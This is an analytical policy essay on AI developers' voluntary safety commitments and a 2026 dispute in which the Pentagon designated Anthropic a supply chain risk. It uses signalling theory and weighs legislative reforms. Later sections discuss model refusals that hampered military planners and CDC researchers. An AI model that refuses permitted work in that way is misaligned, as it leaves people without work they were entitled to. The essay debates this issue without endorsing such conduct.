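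But the 53% figure measures public evidence that companies kept their promises, not the share they kept. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish any. This matters most for model weights, because a careful company might well not disclose how it protects them. Other low scores also have innocent explanations. Apple signed in July 2024 and had five months to show results, while the first seven companies had well over a year. Some signatories mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that it had not yet promised much.

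Conversely, some companies get credit in the scores for keeping promises that changed nothing, because they would have tested their models and published reports without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would help to show whether it had any effect. They blame much of the uncertainty on the promises, which were often vague and came with no system for checking them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* likewise treats voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs it compares, and adds that they are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way.

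A later set of promises fits the same pattern. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, though no government had threatened them for keeping their promise.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of companies drop a given promise within a year when nobody objects to it, and that 30% drop it when a government threatens them. Two-thirds of the threatened companies that dropped the promise would then have done so anyway, but a reporter who looked only at threatened companies could blame coercion for every broken promise. Measuring the effect of the threat would require following similar companies that nobody threatened, and no study of AI commitments has done that.

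### What can so few cases show?

The table counts the time to first relief from the start of the penalty.

| Institution | Demand | Penalty | First relief | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | None stated in the orders | Loss of clearances and access; pressure on clients | 1 to 6 days | Held out | Won in the trial court; appeals argued May 2026 |
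| Paul Weiss | None stated in the order | A similar order | Did not sue | Gave way after 6 days | Promised $40 million of free work; order withdrawn |
| Eight other law firms | Free legal work and changes to diversity policies | Prospect of an order | Did not sue | Gave way | Promised $900 million of free work |
| Columbia | New disciplinary rules; outside control of a department | About $400 million cancelled | Did not sue | Gave way after 14 days | Paid $221 million; most grants restored |
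| Harvard | Changes to governance, hiring and admissions | About $2.2 billion frozen at first | 142 days | Held out, with limited changes | Nearly $2.7 billion restored; appeal argued October 2026 |
| Anthropic | All lawful uses of Claude | Government-wide ban and two designations | 34 days for the ban and one designation; none for the other | Held out | One designation set aside, the other upheld |
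| OpenAI, Google, xAI | All lawful uses of their models | None publicly threatened | Not needed | Accepted, some with written limits | Contracts for classified work |

There is some evidence that delay makes institutions give way. Among the institutions that the government had already penalised and that then either sued or settled, four of the five law firms sued, and they could expect relief within days. Only one of the six universities sued (Harvard did, while Columbia, Pennsylvania, Brown, Cornell and Northwestern settled), and they could expect to wait months for research money. If the kind of institution made no difference, and five of the eleven were always going to sue, the chance that at least four of those five would be law firms is about 7%.

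That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It treats the eleven decisions as independent, although each institution was watching the others. It also leaves out universities such as Princeton that lost grants but neither sued nor settled. And law firms differ from universities in much more than how quickly courts ruled. They can write their own briefs, they had an unusually strong legal case, and fighting the government can help a firm promote its litigation services. Universities also depend on federal research money more than any law firm depends on access to federal buildings.

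The law firms that fought and those that settled make a better comparison in some ways, because they had the same courts and nearly the same legal case. Something besides T must therefore have decided which firms settled. The most likely explanations are that firms expected to lose clients whatever a judge did and that the deals required little of them. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if relief had taken six months. The four firms might have sued anyway, or Perkins Coie might have run short of clients by the summer and settled too.

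The sample includes only one AI developer, Anthropic, because no other is known to have faced a formal penalty for keeping a safety commitment. Anthropic was growing faster than almost any company in history at the time. Officials also choose whom to threaten. They may pick the institutions they expect to give way or those that have annoyed them most, and either choice would distort the count of those that did.

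The count also misses institutions that gave way privately. We know that eight law firms gave way without receiving an order mainly because the President liked to announce the deals. An official who calls an AI developer about a clause in its usage policy may prefer not to announce any concession.

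## Can bearing the penalty make a company's commitment more believable?

In January 2026, outsiders had little evidence that Anthropic would give up anything important for its two limits, because no customer had yet made the company lose much by keeping them. By April the government had publicly called the company a danger and the Pentagon was replacing Claude, yet the limits were still in the usage policy. Doubters now had good reason to trust the promise more. A penalty that makes some companies drop their commitments may therefore make the commitments of companies that keep them more believable. A slow court might even help, because a company that accepts a longer wait shows it will give up more.

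### Learning from what a company gives up

An act is a costly signal of what someone values if a person who didn't value it would not accept the burden of the act. The standard account is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose some job applicants are worth $200,000 to an employer and others $100,000, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs the weaker applicants $100,000 in fees and effort, but only $50,000 for the stronger ones, who find studying easier. Employers pay $200,000 to anyone with eighteen months of education and $100,000 to everyone else. A weaker applicant would have to spend $150,000 to earn an extra $100,000, so he doesn't get the education, while a stronger one spends $75,000 and gains $25,000 overall. Employers can then rely on the qualification to identify stronger applicants, even if the course taught nothing useful.

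A supply chain risk designation harms an insincere company as much as a sincere one, but the sincere company holds out because it values keeping the promise more. Observers can learn from that choice if they know roughly how much the company gave up. Anthropic showed more commitment by risking the designation than by risking its $200 million contract. Losing the contract would have been a small sacrifice, since thezvi put it at less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue and thought it was almost certainly losing money.

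The earlier model gives an idea of how much observers can learn. Suppose the company recovers none of its losses, and observers think V, the value of the commitment to the company, is equally likely to be anything from zero to $300 million. Before any test, they see a 40% chance that the company would bear a cost of $180 million to keep its promise. If the company holds out when doing so costs $145 million, V must be at least $145 million. Most of the remaining range is above $180 million, so the chance rises to 77%.

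| Wait for relief | Cost of holding out | Share of companies that hold out | Chance that a company that held out would bear $180 million | Chance that a company that gave way would have borne it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $108 million | 64% | 63% | 0% |
| 6 months | $145 million | 52% | 77% | 0% |
| 24 months | $252 million | 16% | 100% | 29% |

So with delay, fewer companies hold out, and people learn more about those that do. But the average across all the companies is 40% in every row. The penalty sorts the companies without making any of them care more about the promise. In the last row it also sorts them badly, since more than a quarter of the companies that gave way would have paid $180 million to keep their word.

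Whether this is a good trade depends on who relies on the promise. A hospital choosing one AI supplier benefits from knowing which developer is stubborn. Someone who wants no developer to help with mass surveillance is worse off, because fewer developers still refuse.

### What did Anthropic expect to pay?

The table uses the cost a company expects when it makes its choice. For Anthropic on 26 February, that cost may have been quite low. According to thezvi, prediction markets put the chance of a supply chain risk designation at only 16% shortly before the deadline. If a six-month penalty would cost $145 million and the company sees a 16% chance of it, the expected cost of refusing is about $23 million. A refusal at that expected cost raises the observers' estimate only from 40% to 43%.

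Anthropic's conduct over the following week was better evidence. By then the designation was real and Michael was still negotiating, so the company could apparently have escaped it by accepting all lawful uses, but it didn't accept them.

The government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model under any contract complicates this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the argument as a concession that accepting the Department's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. If so, Anthropic sacrificed nothing by refusing, and its refusal did not signal commitment. But three days earlier, Hegseth had told Amodei that accepting the terms would spare the company. Observers should judge the refusal by what Anthropic believed at the time, and it had good reason to believe Hegseth.

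### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists have studied the same problem in disputes between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to show that a threat or promise is serious. He can sink costs, for example by spending money to mobilise troops, which he can't recover whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by making a public pledge, which hurts him only if he breaks it and angers voters at home. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this distinction with separating two ideas that scholars had often confused. Sinking costs reveals how much a leader already cares, while tying his hands gives him a new reason to follow through.

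Anthropic incurred a sunk cost when it lost business because of the designation. It also tied its hands by declaring, in its reply to Hegseth's post, that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits. After that, retreating would have been far more embarrassing than quietly conceding in January.

Suppose that such a vow adds $40 million to the cost of breaking the promise. With a six-month wait, the share of companies that hold out then rises from 52% to 65%. If a company that made the vow holds out, there is an 82% chance that it would bear $180 million for the same promise. The chance is only 62% for another promise that it values equally but has made no vow about, since it may have held out only because of the vow. Anthropic's defence of its two limits is similarly weak evidence about its other promises, and the company dropped its promise to pause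 training in the same week.

Staff and customers can keep a company from backing down even if it has made no promise, which is why thezvi thought Anthropic could not retreat. He added that Anthropic might even lose the trust of its own AI if it reversed course. This was a commentator's guess, and because Anthropic never reversed course, nobody found out how many employees would have left.

Amodei's message to his staff made it harder for him to retreat. Within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth, he wrote to them that the company had held its red lines "with integrity" and dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The message leaked, and on 5 March he apologised for it in a statement published by Anthropic, which also restated the two red lines. He could easily apologise for the tone, but abandoning the red lines would have meant contradicting what he had just told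 the people he most needed to keep.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also makes war more likely, because a leader who cannot back down may face an opponent who also refuses to.

### When refusing brings in customers

Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the penalties, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% the same day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 2 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Four days later, Fortune (2026) cited the company's figure of more than a million sign-ups a day and reported that Claude was the top AI app in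 Apple's store in over twenty countries.

The public clearly noticed the refusal, and many people approved of it. It is less clear whether they believed Anthropic's promises more as a result. Signing up was free, and some of the growth since January came before the dispute. Many users were also reacting against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and had not necessarily formed a view on how Anthropic would act under future pressure.

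Business customers reacted differently. The hundred or more that contacted Anthropic in fear, along with some worried investors, may have believed its promise completely. A customer that depends on federal contracts has reason to be nervous about a supplier that has just shown it will fight the government. A more credible commitment can therefore lose a company business as well as win it.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted in April that some evidence suggested Anthropic had "financially benefited from its refusal". The court was deciding how urgently the company needed help, but the remark also matters for credibility, because an insincere company will also refuse if refusing is profitable.

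Suppose the company in the example expects the publicity to bring in $60 million of new business. Holding out through a six-month wait then costs it only $85 million on balance. If it holds out, the chance that it would bear a $180 million loss with no publicity to offset it is 56%, compared with 77% before. If the expected value of the publicity is $145 million or more, every company in the example holds out, so observers learn nothing from it.

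Anthropic could not have counted on a million sign-ups a day when it refused, although it must have known that a company with its brand would win some admirers. The popularity that followed barely changes what people learned in February and March, but it weakens the next refusal as evidence, whichever company makes it, because every developer has now seen that defying the Pentagon can be good for business. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, already describes the company's loud concern about safety as good public relations. A company that refuses for the publicity would also have no reason to refuse an official's private request.

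A cost that a company can earn back may still make its commitment more believable. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of signal to Fearon's: instalment costs, which the sender pays over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover by following through. A company that loses contracts by keeping its promise, then attracts customers who admire it for that, is paying something like a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. The experiments did not involve companies facing officials, so they only modestly support the idea that profitable refusals still persuade people.

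### Does refusing once prevent the next threat?

A company that refuses might also gain a reputation that discourages later threats. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), the economist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle in this idea. A chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war that leaves both with nothing.

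The chain would like to be known for starting price wars. But in the twentieth town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival there will enter. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a price war would not scare off the twentieth rival, so it expects the chain to share the market, and it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain never fights anyone. Selten found no flaw in the logic but said that he would still fight the early entrants if he were running the chain.

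In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this reasoning fails if the rivals have even a small doubt about the chain's owner. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that he enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner then has a reason to fight early, because sharing would prove that he is ordinary. With Selten's numbers, Kreps and Wilson's solution implies that rivals stay out of the first fourteen towns.

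If Anthropic is the chain store and officials are its rivals, each refusal should make the next official less hopeful of winning a concession. At February's 14% chance of success, an official had to gain about six times as much from a concession as he would lose from a refusal for a demand to be worthwhile. If the refusal has cut that chance to 5%, he would need to gain nineteen times as much.

However, Selten's rivals stay out because a price war would hurt them. An official who loses nothing when a company refuses has no reason to be deterred, and one who wants to punish the company may welcome a refusal. The California court concluded in August that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. Hegseth does not seem to regret making the threat. After the September ruling, he posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court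 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Department is also like the chain. It buys from thousands of suppliers, and if one of them wins a limit on how the military uses its product, others may ask for the same. It has far more future negotiations at stake than Anthropic does, and so more reason to accept a loss now to look tough in later ones. When both sides are trying to build a reputation for firmness, their efforts may prolong the fight instead of preventing it.

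Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that its public positions could still bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the risk that export controls on its models would return, but told investors that it expected to keep speaking out. These disputes don't test the reputation theory directly, since there is no sign that any of them began as a demand to drop a safety commitment. The Pentagon may have stopped pressing Anthropic about the two limits simply because it has found other suppliers.

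### One company's promise and everyone else's

Even if Anthropic's promises are now more believable, other AI companies' promises may not be. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, written before the deadline, warned that rivals who undercut Anthropic would expose the whole industry's commitments as "marketing slogans". It argued that developers had leverage because the Pentagon had so few frontier models to choose from, but only if they acted together. They did not, and each of Anthropic's main competitors accepted some version of all lawful uses.

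How much people infer about one company from another's conduct depends on how similar they think the companies are. Suppose people think AI developers are equally likely to be mostly serious, in which case 80% would hold out under a threat, or mostly not, in which case only 20% would. They start by giving any developer a 50% chance of holding out. When one developer holds out, their estimate for the others rises to 68%. If a second developer then gives way, the estimate drops back to 50%, and if three give way, it drops to 24%. In that last case, people trust the rest of the industry much less than they did before anyone was threatened, even though the first developer kept its promise.

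No official publicly threatened OpenAI, Google or xAI, so it would be unfair to say they gave in. But people who don't read the contracts may well think they did.

Other companies also learn from what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar penalties, imposed without any findings or process. A developer that fears this can make its promises vaguer, so that it can later satisfy an official without obviously breaking its word. It can then keep such a promise under heavy pressure without revealing what it values. Developers may also disclose less. Lansing quotes Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors".

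Slow courts may discourage clear promises most among the developers that would have kept them. Suppose a clear public limit would bring a developer $20 million in goodwill from staff and customers. If an official threatens the developer and court relief takes six months, keeping the limit costs $145 million. For a developer that would keep it, the promise is worth making only if the chance of a threat is below about 14%, or below 8% if relief takes two years. A developer that cares little about the limit risks less by promising, because it can give way as soon as an official objects.

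## What would shorten the gap, and what would it cost the government?

Congress could lower the cost of holding out in several ways, such as warning companies earlier, speeding up the courts or paying compensation. The table shows the expected cost of holding out under each change, in millions of dollars, for a company with a good legal case and one with a poor case. It starts from the earlier example, in which the penalty costs the company $10 million a month, a court lifts it after six months if the company wins, and nobody repays the losses.

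| Change to the law | 80% chance of winning | 30% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 145 | 367 |
| A month's notice, with a one-in-ten chance of persuading the official | 128 | 324 |
| Courts must rule within three months | 123 | 359 |
| The government repays half the losses of a company that wins | 123 | 358 |
| An automatic 100-day pause, with a ruling by the end of it | 94 | 328 |
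| A narrower definition of supply chain risk, which raises the chance of winning to 90% | 101 | 101 |
| The penalty expires after a year | 67 | 92 |

If the company values its commitment at $130 million and has a good case, any one of these changes would make it hold out. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company challenging a section 4713 designation may be much closer to the right-hand column, where only the last two changes would. Faster courts and compensation do little for a company that expects to lose.

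### Notice for suppliers the Pentagon has already vetted

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is an annual law on military policy that Congress almost always passes. Representative George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the 2027 bill that would require the Department to notify a domestic supplier with a facility security clearance, and let it respond, when the Department "identifies and acts on" a supply chain risk, according to a list of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee (2026). The Department would also have to report more to Congress. The committee evidently adopted the package containing the amendment, since other items from that package appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

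The committee's summary does not specify when the government must give notice. If notice can come at the same time as the exclusion, a supplier gains little under section 4713, which already provides for a hearing eventually. Section 3252 provides for no hearing, so even a late one would be an improvement.

The government would give up little with this change, because it covers only companies that the Department has already investigated. A hostile foreign supplier would get no warning, but neither would a small developer that has no clearance of its own and whose model reaches the Pentagon through a cloud company.

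### A pause modelled on bid protests

A company that loses a competition for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3553, a protest within ten days of the award normally stops work on the contract, and the company does not have to persuade a judge first. The office then has 100 days to decide. The contracting agency can override the pause if a senior official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances rule out waiting, or that going ahead is in the country's best interests. In the 2024 fiscal year, the office upheld 16% of the protests it decided on the merits, but protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies corrected their own mistakes.

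Congress deliberately kept supply chain exclusions out of this system. The law that sends section 4713 cases to the D.C. Circuit also forbids bid protests over these exclusions, so Congress would have to reverse that decision to create a similar pause.

The pause would also be only as strong as the limits on overriding it. In the example, holding out costs the company $94 million if the pause holds and $145 million if the official overrides it, so the company holds out as long as it puts the chance of an override below about 70%. For Anthropic, an override would have been almost certain, because Hegseth could have reused the claim of urgency that let him skip the notice under section 4713. Bidders can ask the Court of Federal Claims to reject an override, and a pause for designations would need a similarly quick check.

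An automatic pause would also protect suppliers who are real threats. If one designated supplier in twenty is a saboteur who could do $2 billion of damage in 100 days, the pause would cost the government an average of $100 million per designation, about twice what it would save the honest companies. The agency could avoid much of this cost by keeping the right to switch the product off immediately in its own systems, so that the pause delayed only the public label and the ban on contractors' use of the product. Malicious code in a contractor's system could still do harm, and officials would need the override there.

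The government has waited about this long before. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, fearing that Russian intelligence could exploit it. The agencies had to find the software within 30 days and plan its removal within 60, but they did not have to start removing it until day 90. Kaspersky could respond in writing in the meantime. If officials could give three months to a supplier they suspected of exposing the government to Russian spies, they could probably give Anthropic one month.

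### Deadlines, expiry dates and compensation

Congress could order the D.C. Circuit to decide section 4713 cases within three months, instead of the seven it took in Anthropic's case. In the example, this lowers the cost of holding out from $152 million to $123 million. But judges who are short of time may be more inclined to trust the Department, and if that lowers the company's chance of winning from 80% to only 78%, the company gives way again. The Anthropic judges asked for further briefs after the hearing, which suggests that they would have found three months tight.

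An expiry date helps more because it limits what a company loses if the court rules against it. Ordinary debarment already has one. The government would give up little, because it could renew the designation of a supplier that was still dangerous. But officials may renew designations automatically, as the Pentagon repeatedly did with its list of Chinese military companies. For the company with a 30% chance of winning, a 14% chance that the Department renews the designation indefinitely is enough to make it give in. Congress could require new evidence and a hearing before each renewal.

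Compensation would be cheap by the Pentagon's standards, if the $180 million of deals that Anthropic said it had lost by March is any guide. Officials who fear large awards may hesitate to exclude a dangerous supplier, but that fear would usually be weak, because most court awards against the government come from a central Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget. For the same reason, compensation would help the company but do little to discourage the threat. In 2002 Congress made agencies repay the fund for awards in discrimination and whistleblower cases. It could do the same for unlawful designations, but that would also make officials more hesitant to exclude dangerous suppliers.

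A right to recover legal fees would cost the government even less. It wouldn't change Anthropic's decision, but it might allow a small developer to litigate in two courts at once.

### What should count as a supply chain risk?

Changing the definition would do more than changing the timetable. CCIA objects that the September ruling treats openly stated contract terms like hidden sabotage. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, a cross-party letter to the leaders of the two Armed Services committees made a similar complaint about section 3252 before the designation. The signatories argued that Congress intended the power to be used against companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow.

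The simplest reform would require the government to show that a supplier has bad intent, but this would severely limit when the government could act. Officials often cannot prove a motive, or can prove it only with secret evidence. A foreign supplier with no hostile intentions today may also be unable to refuse its own government next year.

A safer rule would exempt only limits that a supplier disclosed in writing before the government bought the product. The Department could still exclude suppliers that are secretive, careless or under foreign control. Anthropic's two limits would be exempt, since the Department knew about them when it adopted Claude. The exemption would not cover unexpected refusals that result from a model's training, which were one of the judges' main worries.

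Representative Sam Liccardo tried to restrict the penalty instead of the definition. By 2 March, three days after the posts, he was preparing an amendment to the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, along party lines (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). The committee's chairman, French Hill, said that the Act was for managing scarcity and warned against "undercutting all government authority". He also argued that military suppliers will always face uses of their products that they dislike, and that a government which insists on those uses is not necessarily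 retaliating. Hill was right that the amendment was an odd fit for the Act, but his point about retaliation does not explain why the government would need a blacklist when it could buy elsewhere.

### Could Congress adopt the two limits itself?

If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans by AI, no company would have to defend that limit alone. Contracts for "all lawful uses" would also no longer permit such surveillance, so the terms would change for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic without renegotiation.

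The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Armed Services Committee reported in June, would partly shorten the gap. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of its text on military AI to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they chose targets. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

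The Senate text is weaker than Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare. It still lets an autonomous weapon select and attack a target if people have exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing Directive 3000.09 that has never had a clear definition. Liang says the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons. If the bill passed, Anthropic would still have to defend the part of its limit that goes beyond the law.

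Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang finds its protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. This matters because agencies can already legally buy location records and browsing histories and analyse them with AI, as the Internet Governance Project explains. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for a contract term against the bulk collection of Americans' public information. A ban that did not clearly cover purchased data would leave much of that dispute unresolved.

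Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, is stricter. It would forbid autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver signed personally by the Secretary, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). That would make clear who was responsible, but the official who threatened Anthropic would grant the waivers. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected the committee's starting text to include her measure and that this would mean both parties agreed. Her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) later listed the Act among the bill's achievements, even though she voted against the bill.

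The House version requires much less. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that it gives the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and requires procedures for identifying which commanders are responsible for an autonomous weapon. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group ARI criticizes the House version for not strengthening human oversight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered Hegseth to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so a company that relies on the directive is relying on a rule that its customer can change within months.

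None of this was law by mid-November. The House had narrowly passed its bill in July, mainly on party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a Senate text that only the committee had approved. On 17 November, former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to pass a version without extra restrictions on AI chips (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and either could drop the supplier notice or the rules on AI.

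Writing limits into law also has a drawback, because a rule that suits the models of 2026 may hamper commanders when the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress must review them. This would keep the law up to date, but it would also give officials a regular chance to drop it.

### What could companies do without Congress?

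According to Just Security in February, AI developers had leverage over the Pentagon if they acted together. But each has a reason to drop the limits the others insist on. Suppose three developers would each make $30 million in profit from a shared contract if they all insisted on the same limits. If one drops the limits while the other two keep them, it can take the whole $90 million, so it has to value the limits at more than $60 million to keep them. The Internet Governance Project makes the same point about Anthropic, which a more accommodating competitor could immediately undercut.

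A binding agreement among AI developers would solve this problem but might be illegal. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers whom the city paid to defend poor clients refused new cases until it raised their fees, which it soon did. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott broke antitrust law, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court had already rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. AI developers could argue that their terms concern how a product is used, not its price. The difference is real, but few companies would want to rely on it against a government they had just jointly refused to supply.

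Developers can safely lobby Congress together, and each can decide independently to copy another's published limits. The Defense Production Act also gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they make a voluntary agreement for national defence, but only if the government approves it. The Pentagon would be unlikely to approve an agreement to oppose its own contract terms.

A developer could do more through its own contract. The contract could let either side end it over a disagreement about use, require the developer to support the existing model for six months afterwards, and require the Department to pay a fixed $30 million if it penalises the developer over the same disagreement. The last term would cut the cost of holding out from $145 million to roughly $115 million if the Department pays promptly. This term couldn't stop a Secretary from using his powers, but it could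 make the government pay. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the rules. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages for breaking its promise. The Department's payment would have to be a fixed sum, because federal law generally forbids officials to promise unlimited payments. In return, the Department would get a guaranteed handover, which it needed badly in February.

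Cash reserves help a company survive the wait. In the example, six months of losses come to $60 million. At the company's discount rate of 2% a month, keeping that much idle costs $1.2 million a month, or about $29 million over two years without a threat. A large developer can afford this, but a start-up probably can't, and its investors would rather it spent the money on computing power.

A company can also make it harder for its managers to give in. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This allows them to hold out but does not require them to. A stronger rule would let managers drop a named limit only with the consent of independent trustees and after 90 days' public notice. A chief executive facing a Friday deadline could then truthfully say he had no power to comply. But if the official had also committed himself in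 public, neither could back down. The D.C. Circuit majority might also see the rule as further proof that the supplier controls what the military can do.

### Why a government might want to act first

Commanders have to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Even a model that refuses only one request in 200, at random, has a 39% chance of refusing at least one of the next hundred. A planner who cannot predict which request will fail needs a backup for all of them. No court can help when the failure comes in the middle of an attack, and the soldiers who suffer from it never agreed to the supplier's terms.

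This can matter even when the supplier is not hostile. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how an ordinary commercial developer can shape military decisions by building refusals into a model, updating it at an inconvenient time or threatening to withdraw it. Even the Internet Governance Project, which calls the designation excessive, accepts that the Pentagon has a legitimate concern about built-in restrictions.

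There is also a democratic argument for Thayer's objection to a supplier that becomes part of military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a President who uses AI badly, and Congress can cut his budget, but neither can remove Amodei. A rule that lets Amodei follow his conscience in setting his two limits would also protect an executive who refuses to let the military use his model to defend an ally he dislikes.

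This argument is strongest when the military has no other supplier, because a company's refusal can then decide what the military does, not only what the company sells. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The June memorandum directed the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of models from several developers. Wei and Shu similarly want military systems in which officers can swap one model for another and the government controls the rules on their use. Their proposal is conceptual and rests on a proprietary design whose details they keep secret, but the principle is sensible.

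More suppliers would not necessarily make officials treat developers more gently, because the Department would lose less by cutting one off and could more easily carry out a threat against it. But the Department would also have less reason to make the threat, and much less reason to call the situation an emergency.

The main reply to the government is that it can stop buying from a supplier without blacklisting it. Ending the contract would have fully met Thayer's objection, because a supplier that has left military systems has no veto over them. That alone would not have removed Claude from contractors' software, but the Department could have done so by requiring in its contracts that any AI used for the work be available for all lawful purposes. Existing contractors might have demanded more money for the change, and it would have taken longer than posting an announcement on X. But the rule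 would have applied equally to every developer, and the Department would not have had to call any of them a danger to the country.

The Secretary also does not clearly speak for the voters more than Congress does. Congress has never required AI suppliers to accept every lawful use, and the "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum by Hegseth. Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts are a poor substitute for law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, a criticism that applies to Anthropic's approach as much as the Pentagon's. The Internet Governance Project would rather strengthen companies' own safety policies and protect them from retaliation, because developers often understand the risks of their products best. Legislation, Rosen's solution, is better in the long run, since a company can abandon its policy whenever it likes. Until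 Congress acts, though, a supplier's terms may be the only limit.

### Should every promise be able to withstand a government?

Most of these changes would protect bad promises as well as good ones. A developer might promise its investors never to let safety inspectors examine its models, or promise a foreign customer to refuse work for the US military. Faster courts would help such a company too, as long as the promise was legal.

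Making a promise hard to change is risky because even a good promise can become harmful. Anthropic was free to fix the refusals that hampered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If the company's charter had made the safeguards behind those refusals nearly impossible to change, public health researchers might have had to wait for the trustees to act.

A waiting period is therefore better than a permanent ban on changes. It lets a company correct a mistake but keeps the company from dropping a limit over a weekend because an official has threatened it. If the government still considers the promise harmful, it can ask Congress to outlaw such promises for every company. Legislation takes longer than a designation, which will frustrate an official who is certain he is right, but it requires him to persuade people who did not make the threat.
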